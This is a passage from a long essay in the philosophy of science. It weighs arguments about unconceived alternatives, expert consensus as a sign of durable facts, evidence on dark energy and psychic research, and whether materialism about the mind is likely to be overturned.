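Darwin believed in gemmules, the hereditary particles proposed in his theory of pangenesis, but most of his colleagues did not. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, argue that biologists have long distrusted theories whose only support is that they would explain a lot. The critic George Henry Lewes admired natural selection, which he thought rested on demonstrable facts, but complained that pangenesis was hypothetical throughout. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in pangenesis, starting with the existence of gemmules. Lewes thought that physical causes explain life and Delpino was a vitalist, so their objections did not come from a shared philosophy.

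Both were applying an old standard, the *vera causa* or "true cause", which requires separate evidence that a supposed cause exists and that it can produce the effect. Novick and Scholl think that twentieth-century geneticists eventually met this standard and ruled out whole classes of rivals by doing so.

Their best example is Calvin Bridges's work on fruit flies, published in full in 1916. A female fly has two X chromosomes, and a male has one X from his mother and a Y from his father. When a white-eyed mother mates with a red-eyed father, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white, but a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons have red. Bridges suggested that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so that some eggs get both and others get neither. An egg with both can become a white-eyed daughter, and an egg with neither can become a red-eyed son,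 whose only X comes from his father.

Bridges then looked at the exceptional daughters' cells under a microscope and found two X chromosomes and a Y, as he expected. These flies had the same parents as their ordinary sisters but differed from them in where their X chromosomes came from, so some other substance in the egg could not easily have caused their eye colour.

Biologists still had to find out what genes are made of, and most expected protein. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change another strain. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein in the DNA were causing the change. Avery's group answered that an enzyme known to destroy DNA but not protein stopped the effect, and by 1955 the extracts contained no more than 0.02% protein. One critic then suggested that the DNA merely protected an active protein. Unconceived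 alternatives remained, but they were narrow, and biologists knew how to test them. Whatever the mechanism, the finding that the extract changed the bacteria would stand.

A claim is safer if researchers have detected the thing in question, isolated it and changed it to see what happens. Maxwell's ether would have failed this test in 1880, since nobody had detected it. Scientists can use the test without waiting to see which theories survive, and it is a good reply to Stanford where it applies. But researchers cannot isolate or change a distant galaxy or the early universe, so cosmologists have to rely much more on explanation.

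### Many minds and a leaky urn

Other philosophers, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber, reply that a research community can make up for its members' failings. Galton's theory, for example, appeared only seven years after Darwin's, and today many more people would be looking for alternatives. Stanford answered in 2015 that modern scientists may explore less freely than Victorian gentlemen did, because they depend on grants and reviewers who prefer safe proposals. Both effects are plausible, but it is hard to tell which is larger.

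Samuel Ruhmkorff makes a different objection in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*. If the first five of six suspects have alibis, a detective becomes more suspicious of the sixth rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder. Similarly, each theory that scientists reject should raise our confidence in those that remain, as long as the number of plausible theories is limited. Stanford's cases show that scientists often overlook good alternatives, but they don't show that any remain undiscovered.

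Ruhmkorff also considers what happens if the culprit may not be among the suspects. Imagine an urn of 100 balls, of which one is red and stands for the true theory. There is a 10% chance that the red ball has already fallen out through a leak. Someone draws 90 balls and all are white. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the red ball was never there to be found is now:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 10/100) = 53%

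So a long run of failures can be a good reason to suspect that nobody has thought of the true theory. But the chance that the next ball is red has also risen, from 0.9% to 4.7%. The pessimist and the optimist are both partly right, and how right each is depends on the size of the leak, which we do not know. Ruhmkorff also points out that scientists have no list of all possible theories to draw from.

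Even if there are unconceived alternatives, they may not be very different from what we believe now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Kyle Stanford's induction works only if new theories break radically with old ones. Nobody had conceived of general relativity in 1850, but Newton's law of attraction survived as a close approximation to it, while Darwin's gemmules were abandoned entirely. Stanford's argument therefore needs support from the older pessimistic induction, and it is most worrying in fields where past replacements kept little of the old theories.

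### Pessimism one field at a time

Since fields differ so much, Ruhmkorff recommends judging each by its own record. He starts with medicine, where there are figures. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis examined 45 studies that had reported an effective treatment and had each been cited more than 1,000 times. Later, more powerful studies contradicted 16% of them and found less than half the claimed effect in another 16%. Nobody had properly retested 24%. Of the retested studies, 41% were either contradicted or had claimed more than twice the effect found later. A 1991 study, for example, appeared to show that hormone therapy protects women from heart disease, but larger studies in 1998 and 2002 found no such benefit.

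Under Ioannidis's method, whether a first study counts as refuted or confirmed can depend on the order in which the studies appear. If a first study finds that a drug lowers cholesterol by 65% and a second finds 10%, the first counts as refuted. If the 10% study comes first, it counts as confirmed. The exact percentage of refuted findings is therefore not very meaningful, though the general warning about first results is sound.

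Vinay Prasad and colleagues asked in 2013 how often doctors have to give up something they already do. They read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010, and found 363 that tested an established practice:

| Result of the test | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The practice was no better than a lesser or earlier alternative, or was worse | 146 | 40% |
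| The practice was better | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

The study shows that wide use by doctors is weak evidence that a treatment works. But its 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice if they already doubt it, and one leading journal may prefer surprising results.

We can't infer much about physics or basic biology from either figure. Many treatments have small effects that vary from patient to patient, and doctors often adopt them after one or two studies. When many teams search large datasets for links between treatments and health, some will find a link by chance. A physicist measuring the electron's charge has none of these problems, since all electrons are alike and physicists can check the result using different methods. Claims about treatments also differ in kind from basic theories, so a trial in which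 vitamin E fails to prevent heart attacks casts no doubt on the germ theory of disease.

Single results in laboratory biology can also be unreliable. A project that repeated 50 experiments from well-known cancer papers reported in 2021 that the effects were typically 85% smaller than in the originals. But those were new findings, whereas thousands of laboratories rely every day on the fact that DNA carries genes.

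Ruhmkorff adds that local pessimism can never extend to all of science, because the pessimist always has to rely on some scientific methods. Anyone who measures how often medical studies fail, for example, has to trust the statistical methods they use.

### Vickers's 95% rule

Most people cannot judge the evidence in any field for themselves. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that they look at the experts instead. He considers a claim "future-proof", meaning that it will last as long as science does, if it meets two conditions:

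- At least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact.
- Their community is large, international and diverse.

So many scientists would not call a claim a fact unless they had had time to examine it thoroughly. Vickers maintains that no claim meeting his conditions has ever been overturned, despite enormous opportunity. Materialism falls far short of 95% agreement.

The rule is unusual in ignoring the evidence itself. Alai (2022), in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, notes that it conflicts with the common view that agreement can have purely social causes. Vickers relies on agreement because the evidence for a major claim is now too large and too specialised for any one person, even a scientist, to assess. This is a sensible reason to rely on experts, but it does not explain why the threshold should be 95%, and nobody knows whether 90% would do nearly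 as well.

### Geologists and continental drift

The rejection of continental drift looks like a counterexample. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists disagreed, especially in North America. They reasonably objected that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Opinion changed only in the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor found matching stripes of magnetised rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, evidence that new rock was forming at the ridges and spreading outwards.

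Vickers answers in his 2023 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science* that the belief in fixed continents never met either of his conditions. The respected dissenters included Alexander du Toit, who collected evidence for drift in South Africa, and Arthur Holmes in Britain, who suggested around 1930 that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust might carry the continents. Nobody polled geologists at the time, but with such opponents, it is doubtful that 95% of them worldwide would have called fixed continents an established fact. A poll of American geologists alone might have come much closer to 95%, which supports Vickers's insistence on an international community.

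Geologists' later agreement that continents move has passed a better test. Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* answers the suspicion of groupthink by pointing out that the movement can now be measured with instruments. The Atlantic widens by a few centimetres a year. This is good evidence that geologists had agreed for the right reasons. Few other theories can be checked so directly, though. Nobody will ever watch a quark this way, for example.

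Nineteenth-century physics is a harder case for Vickers. Physicists agreed very widely about Newton's mechanics, and he excludes them partly because about 99% of them were men. It is unclear why that matters here, because the evidence was excellent and women with the same training would probably have accepted Newton too. Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, remarks that if diversity requires women, we face the odd question of whether scientists could agree on any facts before universities admitted women. She also objects that "substantial diversity" is vague. People of different sexes and nationalities may all think alike, and adding ever more points of view might make agreement impossible.

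If we exclude these earlier communities, few large and diverse ones remain, most of them recent. Vickers's perfect record therefore covers a much shorter period than "the entire history of science" suggests. It is still impressive for claims such as the motion of the continents, which thousands of researchers have had ample opportunity to refute.

### Asking scientists what they think

Vickers suggests that the public look for signs of serious debate at conferences and in journals. Mößner doubts that outsiders can tell which conferences matter, and she thinks he trusts journals too much. Researchers can raise their publication counts by splitting one result into several papers. Citation scores can also mislead. Peter Higgs, who predicted the Higgs boson, scores 9 on one common measure, while Stephen Hawking scores 76.

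A more direct method is to ask scientists. In June 2023 Vickers and colleagues in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions and asked whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Participants only had to choose one of five answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. 6,807 scientists (34%) responded, a high rate for a survey of this kind, and a large majority of them agreed. The main aim was to show that researchers can measure scientific opinion quickly and repeatedly.

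In a second project in 2024, 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists agreed that at least basic life probably exists beyond the Earth, and fewer than 2% disagreed. Among those who were not neutral, about 98% agreed. But nobody has found any such life, and the question was only whether it is likely. Scientists can agree almost unanimously that something is likely without its being established, so Vickers's rule requires asking them whether they would call it an "established fact".

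*Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* is Vickers's (2024) reply to Mößner and two other reviewers. He reported that over 95% of his audience at a conference of philosophers of science had agreed with the statement about COVID-19, though many of them were not realists. This supports his view that people can accept particular facts without settling the general dispute about realism. It also suggests a limit to his rule, because the claims that nearly everyone accepts tend to be specific, such as which virus causes a disease, and a pessimist about the ultimate nature of matter may accept them too.

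### Is dark energy constant?

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the cause dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology its density never changes, but this widely held view has recently come into question. Physicists describe dark energy by a number *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if the density is constant.

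The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, tests this by mapping galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 480 million light years. By measuring how large this distance looks at different times in the past, astronomers can work out how fast the universe has expanded. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration published results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. It allowed *w* to change with the size of the universe, *a*, which is 1 today:

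*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

Constant dark energy requires *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0. When the collaboration combined its data with the oldest light in the universe and one set of exploding stars, it got about −0.75 and −0.86. With these values, dark energy was densest when the universe was about 70% of its present size and has been thinning out since. The strength of the evidence depends on which other data are included:

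| Data combined with DESI's | Preference for changing dark energy | Odds of a gap this large by chance if it is constant |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest light only | 3.1 sigma | About 1 in 500 |
| Also the Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8 sigma | About 1 in 200 |
| Also the Union3 supernovae | 3.8 sigma | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Also the Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2 sigma | About 1 in 37,000 |

Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma, or odds of less than one in a million, before they announce a discovery. They have good reason to wait here, because different supernova samples give different strengths for the effect, and a small error in measuring the supernovae's brightness could look like the effect. In November 2025 the Dark Energy Survey team recalibrated its supernovae, and the highest figure in the table fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma.

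If dark energy does turn out to change, Vickers's rule will not clearly have failed. Constancy was the simplest assumption that fitted the data, and many cosmologists were working to test it, so it is unlikely that 95% would have called it an established fact. The finding that the universe's expansion has been speeding up does not depend on that assumption. Change would not be a complete surprise either, since physicists had published theories of a varying dark energy by 1988, ten years before anyone had good evidence that dark energy exists. One of those theories may be right, but DESI's formula describes only how dark energy might have changed, not what it is, and the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

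## The argument that materialism will be overturned next

Cosmologists cannot say what would replace constant dark energy, but some critics of materialism are confident that the next big change in science will be to accept the mind as a basic part of the world rather than a product of matter. A few compare this change to the move from geocentrism to heliocentrism.

### Who expects materialism to fall

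Rupert Sheldrake, a biologist who trained at Cambridge, argued in *The Science Delusion* (2012) that materialism began as a working assumption and has become a creed. He listed ten dogmas, including the beliefs that matter is unconscious, that the laws of nature never change, that the brain stores memories as physical traces and that telepathy is an illusion. He turned each dogma into a question for scientists to investigate. A materialist could accept some of his alternatives, such as the idea that the laws of nature change.

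Sheldrake also contributed to a shorter statement, *Manifesto for a post-materialist science* (Beauregard, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014). The *Manifesto* grants that materialist methods have greatly increased our understanding of nature, but argues that materialism became an ideology in the nineteenth century and now keeps scientists from studying the mind properly. Its evidence comes from quantum mechanics, psychic phenomena, near-death experiences and mediums. It concludes that mind is as basic as matter, and that the brain transmits and receives mental activity but does not produce it. Its last point suggests that the shift to post-materialist science may be even more pivotal than the shift to heliocentrism.

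The neuroscientist Mario Beauregard has since put it more bluntly, writing in *The Emerging Post-Materialist Paradigm* that the materialist paradigm "has started to crumble". The word "paradigm" comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists usually work within a shared framework and replace it when unsolved problems build up and a better framework is available. Schwartz, Woollacott and colleagues (2018) also invoke Kuhn in *The Academy for the Advancement of Postmaterialist Sciences*.

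The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup relies less on history. He thinks that the universe is one mind and that people are parts of it that have split off, much as several personalities can form in a patient with dissociative identity disorder. Kastrup (2020), in *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, says we ask physicalists how matter gives rise to consciousness because we want to know whether this plausibly happens, and that we would need the explanation much less if we already had an example. For his own view, he offers these patients as an example of one mind splitting into several. But a patient's personalities all share one brain, so they are weak evidence that a universe could split in the same way.

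Thomas Nagel, the best-known philosopher in this group, argues mainly from consciousness and reason. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he claims that physics describes the world from no point of view and so leaves out what experiences are like. On reason, he argues that natural selection favours beliefs that help us survive. This might explain why we are good at spotting predators, but he doubts that it explains why we can discover truths of logic or physics. If our confidence in arguments were only a useful habit, we would have less reason to trust them, including those for evolution. Nagel, an atheist, suggests that nature has a built-in tendency to produce minds.

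A materialist can answer that animals that reason badly about causes tend to die, and that people have used instruments, proofs and criticism from others to extend this modest ability to reason. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected to another of Nagel's assumptions, that a good explanation must show that conscious life was likely to appear. Unlikely things happen, and a theory can explain how one came about without showing that it was likely.

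Nagel was willing to bet that the present consensus "will come to seem laughable in a generation or two", though he added that the next consensus might be just as wrong.

### From comparison to argument

None of these writers sets out the comparison with geocentrism as a formal argument, but it needs something like the following premises:

1. Nearly all experts accept materialism, as they once accepted geocentrism.
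2. Materialism is the same kind of claim as the theories that scientists have overturned.
3. Evidence that materialists cannot explain is accumulating, as it did before earlier revolutions.
4. The view that replaces it will make mind fundamental.

The surveys contradict the first premise, since only about half of philosophers and fewer than two-thirds of neuroscientists accept materialism about the mind. That is also too little agreement to meet Vickers's criterion for claims that will last. Failing the criterion leaves open whether materialism will be overturned, but it is not evidence that materialism is false, and the rival views have even less support.

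Scientific American's *The Rise of Neo-Geocentrism* makes the opposite comparison and likens people who treat mind as fundamental to geocentrists. It argues that they attribute consciousness to the whole cosmos even though, as far as we know, it occurs only in brains, which evolved fairly recently on one planet. Both comparisons are easy to make, and neither is evidence about what consciousness is.

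### Theory, research policy or view of the world

The second premise is true only if materialism is a scientific theory. In the 1950s the psychologist and philosopher U. T. Place proposed that it is, because scientists can investigate the hypothesis that sensations are brain processes. Van Fraassen doubts that materialists would give up their view if such a hypothesis failed. If no brain process turned out to predict people's decisions, for example, materialists would probably settle for one that fixes the chances of each decision, just as they accepted that nothing predicts when a radioactive atom will decay.

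Materialism can also be a research policy of looking for physical causes first. A policy is neither true nor false, but it may be unproductive, which is the Manifesto's main complaint. Van Fraassen thinks metaphysical beliefs affect research much less than this complaint implies. He imagines biologists who come to accept that the first horses appeared from nowhere. They would still ask how many there were, what had happened to the air there and whether energy was conserved. If telepathy existed, psychologists could likewise study its range and accuracy without first giving up materialism.

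Materialism, as a general view of what exists, predicts very little, but some possible observations would count against it. For example, if mediums regularly passed on facts that only a dead person had known, it would be hard to maintain that minds depend wholly on brains.

Beauregard and colleagues also treat materialism as closely tied to reductionism, the idea that we can understand complex things through their smallest parts. But materialism could be true even if reductionism is false. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions whether events on a large scale always depend on events on a smaller one. Physicists can convert a description at one scale into one at another. She argues that this procedure is reversible except at certain special points, so the theory does not clearly favour the small scale. She adds that even if she is right, mental events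 might be reducible to physical ones.

### Which way past revisions went

Materialists have a simple reply to the fourth premise. Scientists replaced caloric, phlogiston and the ether with other physical accounts, and they also replaced non-physical accounts, such as vital forces and the minds that steered the planets, with physical ones. If the next revolution resembles these, it will not make mind fundamental.

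There is at least one apparent exception. The physician Franz Mesmer claimed to cure patients with an invisible magnetic fluid, and in 1784 a French royal commission that included Lavoisier and Benjamin Franklin tested the claim. The commissioners led a blindfolded boy past several trees, and he fainted at one that nobody had magnetised. They concluded that imagination caused the effects. This replaced a supposed physical cause with a mental one, but it is consistent with materialism, because materialists regard imagination as something the brain does.

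The example also illustrates the best objection to the reply. Scientists call whatever they accept "physical", as they did with gravity and fields, so it is no surprise that the accounts they accept are always physical. They might call a mental force "physical" too if they ever needed one in their equations.

To meet this objection, materialists need a standard that stays the same when theories change. Jessica Wilson's condition that nothing fundamental is mental is such a standard, because a basic mental force would violate it whatever physicists called it. The pattern is genuine by this standard, because none of the accepted replacements for the eight theories in the earlier table includes a fundamental mind. However, Newton's physics moved in the other direction by leaving room for mental forces that the previous physics had excluded.

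A second objection, which is harder to answer, starts with Galileo's decision to limit physics to properties such as size, shape and motion, and to assign colours, tastes and smells to the perceiver. Nagel and the philosopher Philip Goff both think that physics succeeded partly because it left these qualities out. If so, its successes are poor evidence that it can explain them. Materialists can fairly reply that physiologists have since explained much of what people once credited to the soul, such as growth and reflexes. But those are bodily processes, and the critics are asking why some bodily processes come with experience.

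### Carroll's argument from known physics

The physicist Sean Carroll accepts that physics will change but denies that the change will matter for brains. Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, starts from what physicists call the Core Theory, which combines the known particles and forces with Einstein's gravity where gravity is weak. His argument has four main steps:

1. Physicists define where a theory of this type applies by the energy that particles exchange. Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory up to about 100 billion electronvolts, while chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100. For it to fail in a brain, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of a billion.
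2. A deeper theory may replace it at higher energies, but must give the same results at lower ones. Engineers can still use Newton's theory to send a rocket to the Moon.
3. There may be undiscovered particles, but any that affected ordinary matter strongly enough to influence behaviour would already have shown up in experiments.
4. The Core Theory therefore predicts what the particles in a brain will do, at least as probabilities. Someone who thinks that mind is fundamental must either change those predictions or leave them as they are.

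Carroll considers several ways to change the laws of physics. One is that electrons might have mental states, so that some are "happy" and others "sad". But when physicists calculate how electrons scatter, they add up a contribution from every state an electron can be in, and an extra pair of states would give results that clearly disagree with experiment. Another is that a mind might alter the charge or mass of the electrons in its brain. Energy would then not be conserved unless something mental made up the difference, and nobody has worked out how that would happen.

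If consciousness instead has no effect on matter, and so leaves the predictions of physics unchanged, there could be a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Philosophers call its inhabitants zombies. A zombie Goff would write the same books about consciousness and insist just as sincerely that he was conscious. Carroll concludes that our own claims to be conscious would then be worthless as evidence, although those claims are the main reason for thinking that physics leaves something out.

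Goff, a panpsychist, believes consciousness is a basic feature of matter. In *Putting Consciousness First*, he replies that an electron's charge is a very simple form of consciousness. Physicists describe what charge does without knowing what it is, like someone who plays chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. On this view, consciousness does everything that charge does, and the equations stay the same. *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021) makes a comparison with a laptop, whose hardware plainly does something even though the same program could run on another machine.

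This answers the objection that consciousness would have no effect, but if every prediction stays the same, no experiment can support panpsychism over materialism. Panpsychists also have to explain how tiny conscious particles add up to a human mind. Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?* reports that Goff calls this "the serious challenge".

In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) also leaves the equations unchanged but attributes a mind to the cosmos as a whole. He thinks this mind's purposes explain why there are laws of nature and why their constants allow life. His proposal shows that a fundamental mind is compatible with everything Carroll says about physics. But the evidence for his proposal depends on whether those constants need an explanation and whether purpose explains them better than chance or many universes.

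Goff's other, more adventurous reply is that a whole brain might have powers of its own that add to those of its particles. Someone who knew only the Core Theory would then make false predictions about where the particles end up. Goff denies that this modifies the Core Theory, because the theory could still fully describe what particles do by themselves. The distinction makes little practical difference, since the Core Theory's predictions for brains would be wrong either way.

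It does make the view testable, and Carroll concedes that present data do not strictly exclude it, because collider experiments involve only a few particles at a time. He relies on the principle that a particle responds only to conditions at its own location. He adds that a brain is nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. If it were divided into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, a natural unit of length for an electron, it would contain fewer than one particle per 100,000 cubes.

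Goff answers that neuroscientists know too little about the brain to rule such powers out. One pixel of a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million nerve cells, and when he wrote, researchers had mapped only 70% of the connections in a maggot's brain. They have since completed that map and one of an adult fly's brain, but a wiring diagram does not show whether ordinary chemistry explains everything the cells do. Carroll's argument is strong against new forces and particles but weaker against new behaviour in large, complicated systems, and it does not count against panpsychists who propose no change to physics.

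### Bem's experiments and the attempts to repeat them

Psychic phenomena would be a better reason to expect a revolution, because they are supposed to be observable. In 2011 Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments on whether future events can influence people's present responses. In the first, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct side only after the guess. When the hidden picture was erotic, the students were right in 53.1% of 1,560 trials. That is 48 more than the 780 expected by chance, and luck alone would produce an excess that large in about one in 100 such experiments. With other pictures, the students did no better than chance.

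*Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reports three attempts to repeat another of the nine experiments, in which people had seemed to remember words better if they practised them after the memory test. The attempts had 150 participants in all and found no effect.

In *American Psychologist* in 2018, Etzel Cardeña, a psychologist at Lund University, reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and concluded that they support the reality of psychic phenomena. In one standard design, a person in mild sensory isolation tries to identify which of four pictures someone else is looking at. Guessing at random would be correct 25% of the time, and participants in the pooled studies were correct roughly 30% of the time. Cardeña argued that poor methods or selective publication could not easily explain such results.

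Arthur Reber and James Alcock replied that they had not examined the data because the claims conflict with physics. Beauregard and colleagues complain about this attitude, and their complaint is reasonable. The conflict with physics is a reason to demand very good evidence, but it does not justify ignoring the data.

A better reason for caution about the pooled results comes from a comparison across 15 psychology topics, cited in *Two Replication Studies of a Time-Reversed Priming Task*. The meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the preregistered replications did. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so they cannot choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

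The Transparent Psi Project applied this precaution and several others to Bem's first experiment (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023, *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*). The researchers agreed the design with 29 experts, 15 of whom believed in Bem's interpretation and 14 of whom did not. Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people. The software sent every guess straight to a public archive, and outside auditors checked the procedure. Participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials, which is about 40 fewer correct guesses than expected by chance.

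The study could reliably detect a true rate of 51% but would usually have missed one of 50.2%, so a very small effect remains possible. Some parapsychologists also suspect that sceptical experimenters suppress psychic effects, and most of the laboratory leaders were sceptics. Relying on that explanation makes the original claim very hard to test.

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, then ran three more studies, the last two of them much larger, with 26,483 participants in all:

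| Study | Trials | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bem | 1,560 | 53.07% |
| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, first study | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, second study | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, third study | 217,800 | 50.07% |

In the first of these studies, people guessed slightly worse than chance. The team predicted the same result for the second study and found it, but it disappeared in the third. Chance alone would produce a deviation as large as the second study's about 1 time in 80. Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the more plausible explanation, which seems right, since the direction of the supposed effect had already changed once.

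Near-death experiences are no stronger as evidence. Beauregard and colleagues stress that the brain's electrical activity stops within seconds of a cardiac arrest. In 2023 Sam Parnia and colleagues reported on 567 cardiac arrests in hospitals, during which a tablet near the patient's head displayed pictures. Only 28 survivors were well enough for an interview. Eleven of them had memories that suggested some awareness, but none could identify the picture. Recordings of brain activity also showed that nearly normal brain waves can return during resuscitation, even after half an hour or more, so the patients may have had their experiences while their brains were active.

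Even a confirmed psychic effect would not settle whether materialism is false. Telepathy might depend on an unknown physical signal, although Carroll's argument makes one unlikely. Precognition would challenge physicists' ideas about cause and time at least as much as it would challenge materialism.

### Consciousness as an anomaly

Everyone agrees that consciousness exists, so it is a more serious difficulty for materialism than precognition. But it differs from the anomalies that overturned earlier theories. Newton's theory made a precise prediction about Mercury's orbit that disagreed with observation. Materialists have no equation that predicts the absence of pain. They have not explained why pain exists, but they may be able to do so without abandoning materialism. Irregularities in Uranus's orbit, for example, seemed to be a problem for Newton's theory until astronomers discovered Neptune.

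Goff thinks that this gap cannot close. Physicists describe the world in numbers and causes, and he argues that no such description conveys the redness of a red experience. He concludes that physics cannot explain this redness, because a theory cannot explain something that cannot be stated in its terms. He adds that we are more certain that we have experiences than we are of any scientific finding. Materialists usually accept that we have experiences but deny that we know as much about their nature as Goff claims. A brain state might be a red experience even if no description of it tells a colour-blind person what red looks like.

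Recent experiments have not decided between these positions. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, the Cogitate Consortium tested two leading theories of how consciousness arises in the brain. Supporters of both had agreed in advance which results would count against each. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in patients with epilepsy, implanted electrodes.

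According to integrated information theory, areas at the back of the brain should stay synchronised for as long as someone sees the picture. According to global neuronal workspace theory, there should be a burst of activity at the front when the picture appears and another when it vanishes. The researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation, and they mostly failed to find the second burst. Each theory therefore failed an important test but passed some others.

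The study examined where and when the brain carries information about what a person sees. All the pictures were clearly visible, so it did not compare conscious with unconscious perception. It also did not address why brain activity comes with experience at all. *Science vs Scientism in Consciousness Research* (Goff, 2023) explains why such tests do not undermine materialism. If consciousness turned out to match integrated information perfectly, a materialist would say that the two are identical, a panpsychist would say that conscious particles combine whenever there is enough integrated information, and a dualist would say that a special law of nature links the two. If both theories had failed completely, all three could have waited for a better theory.

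### A worked example with probabilities

Suppose that we are 90% confident that physicists will one day revise their most basic theories. The chance that they will revise them in a way that makes mind fundamental is:

chance of a revision × chance that the revision makes mind fundamental

The result depends almost entirely on the second number:

| Chance that a revision makes mind fundamental | Overall chance |
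|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% |

Raising the first number from 90% to 99% would increase the middle row only from 9% to 9.9%. Examples like phlogiston and the ether mostly support the first number, so a critic can use them to show that scientific theories get overturned while showing very little about the mind.

We could also try to estimate the second number from history. Laplace's rule for such cases is to add one to the number of times something has happened, then divide by the number of opportunities plus two. None of the eight theories in the earlier table was replaced by one in which mind is fundamental, so the rule gives 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If we counted 50 revisions across all the sciences and again found none, it would give about 2%. If we counted only three deep changes in physics, such as Newton's forces, fields without an ether and quantum theory, it would give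 20%.

Nobody knows which of these lists is right. The rule also assumes that the next revision will be like the earlier ones, and that the chance is 50% before we look at any cases. With only three cases, the answer depends largely on that 50%.

People therefore usually disagree about the second number for other reasons. Someone who accepts Goff's argument about redness may put it above 50%, because a finished physics would have to include what present physics leaves out. Someone persuaded by Carroll will put it very low, because a revision at high energies would not change what happens in brains. In *Hempel's Dilemma*, Firt, Hemmo and Shenker doubt that we can be so sure which changes in physics will matter for the mind.

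The calculation also leaves out the possibility that charge is a form of consciousness, as Goff claims. Mind would then already be fundamental, and physicists might never have to revise anything to accommodate it. Past revisions give no indication of how likely that is.
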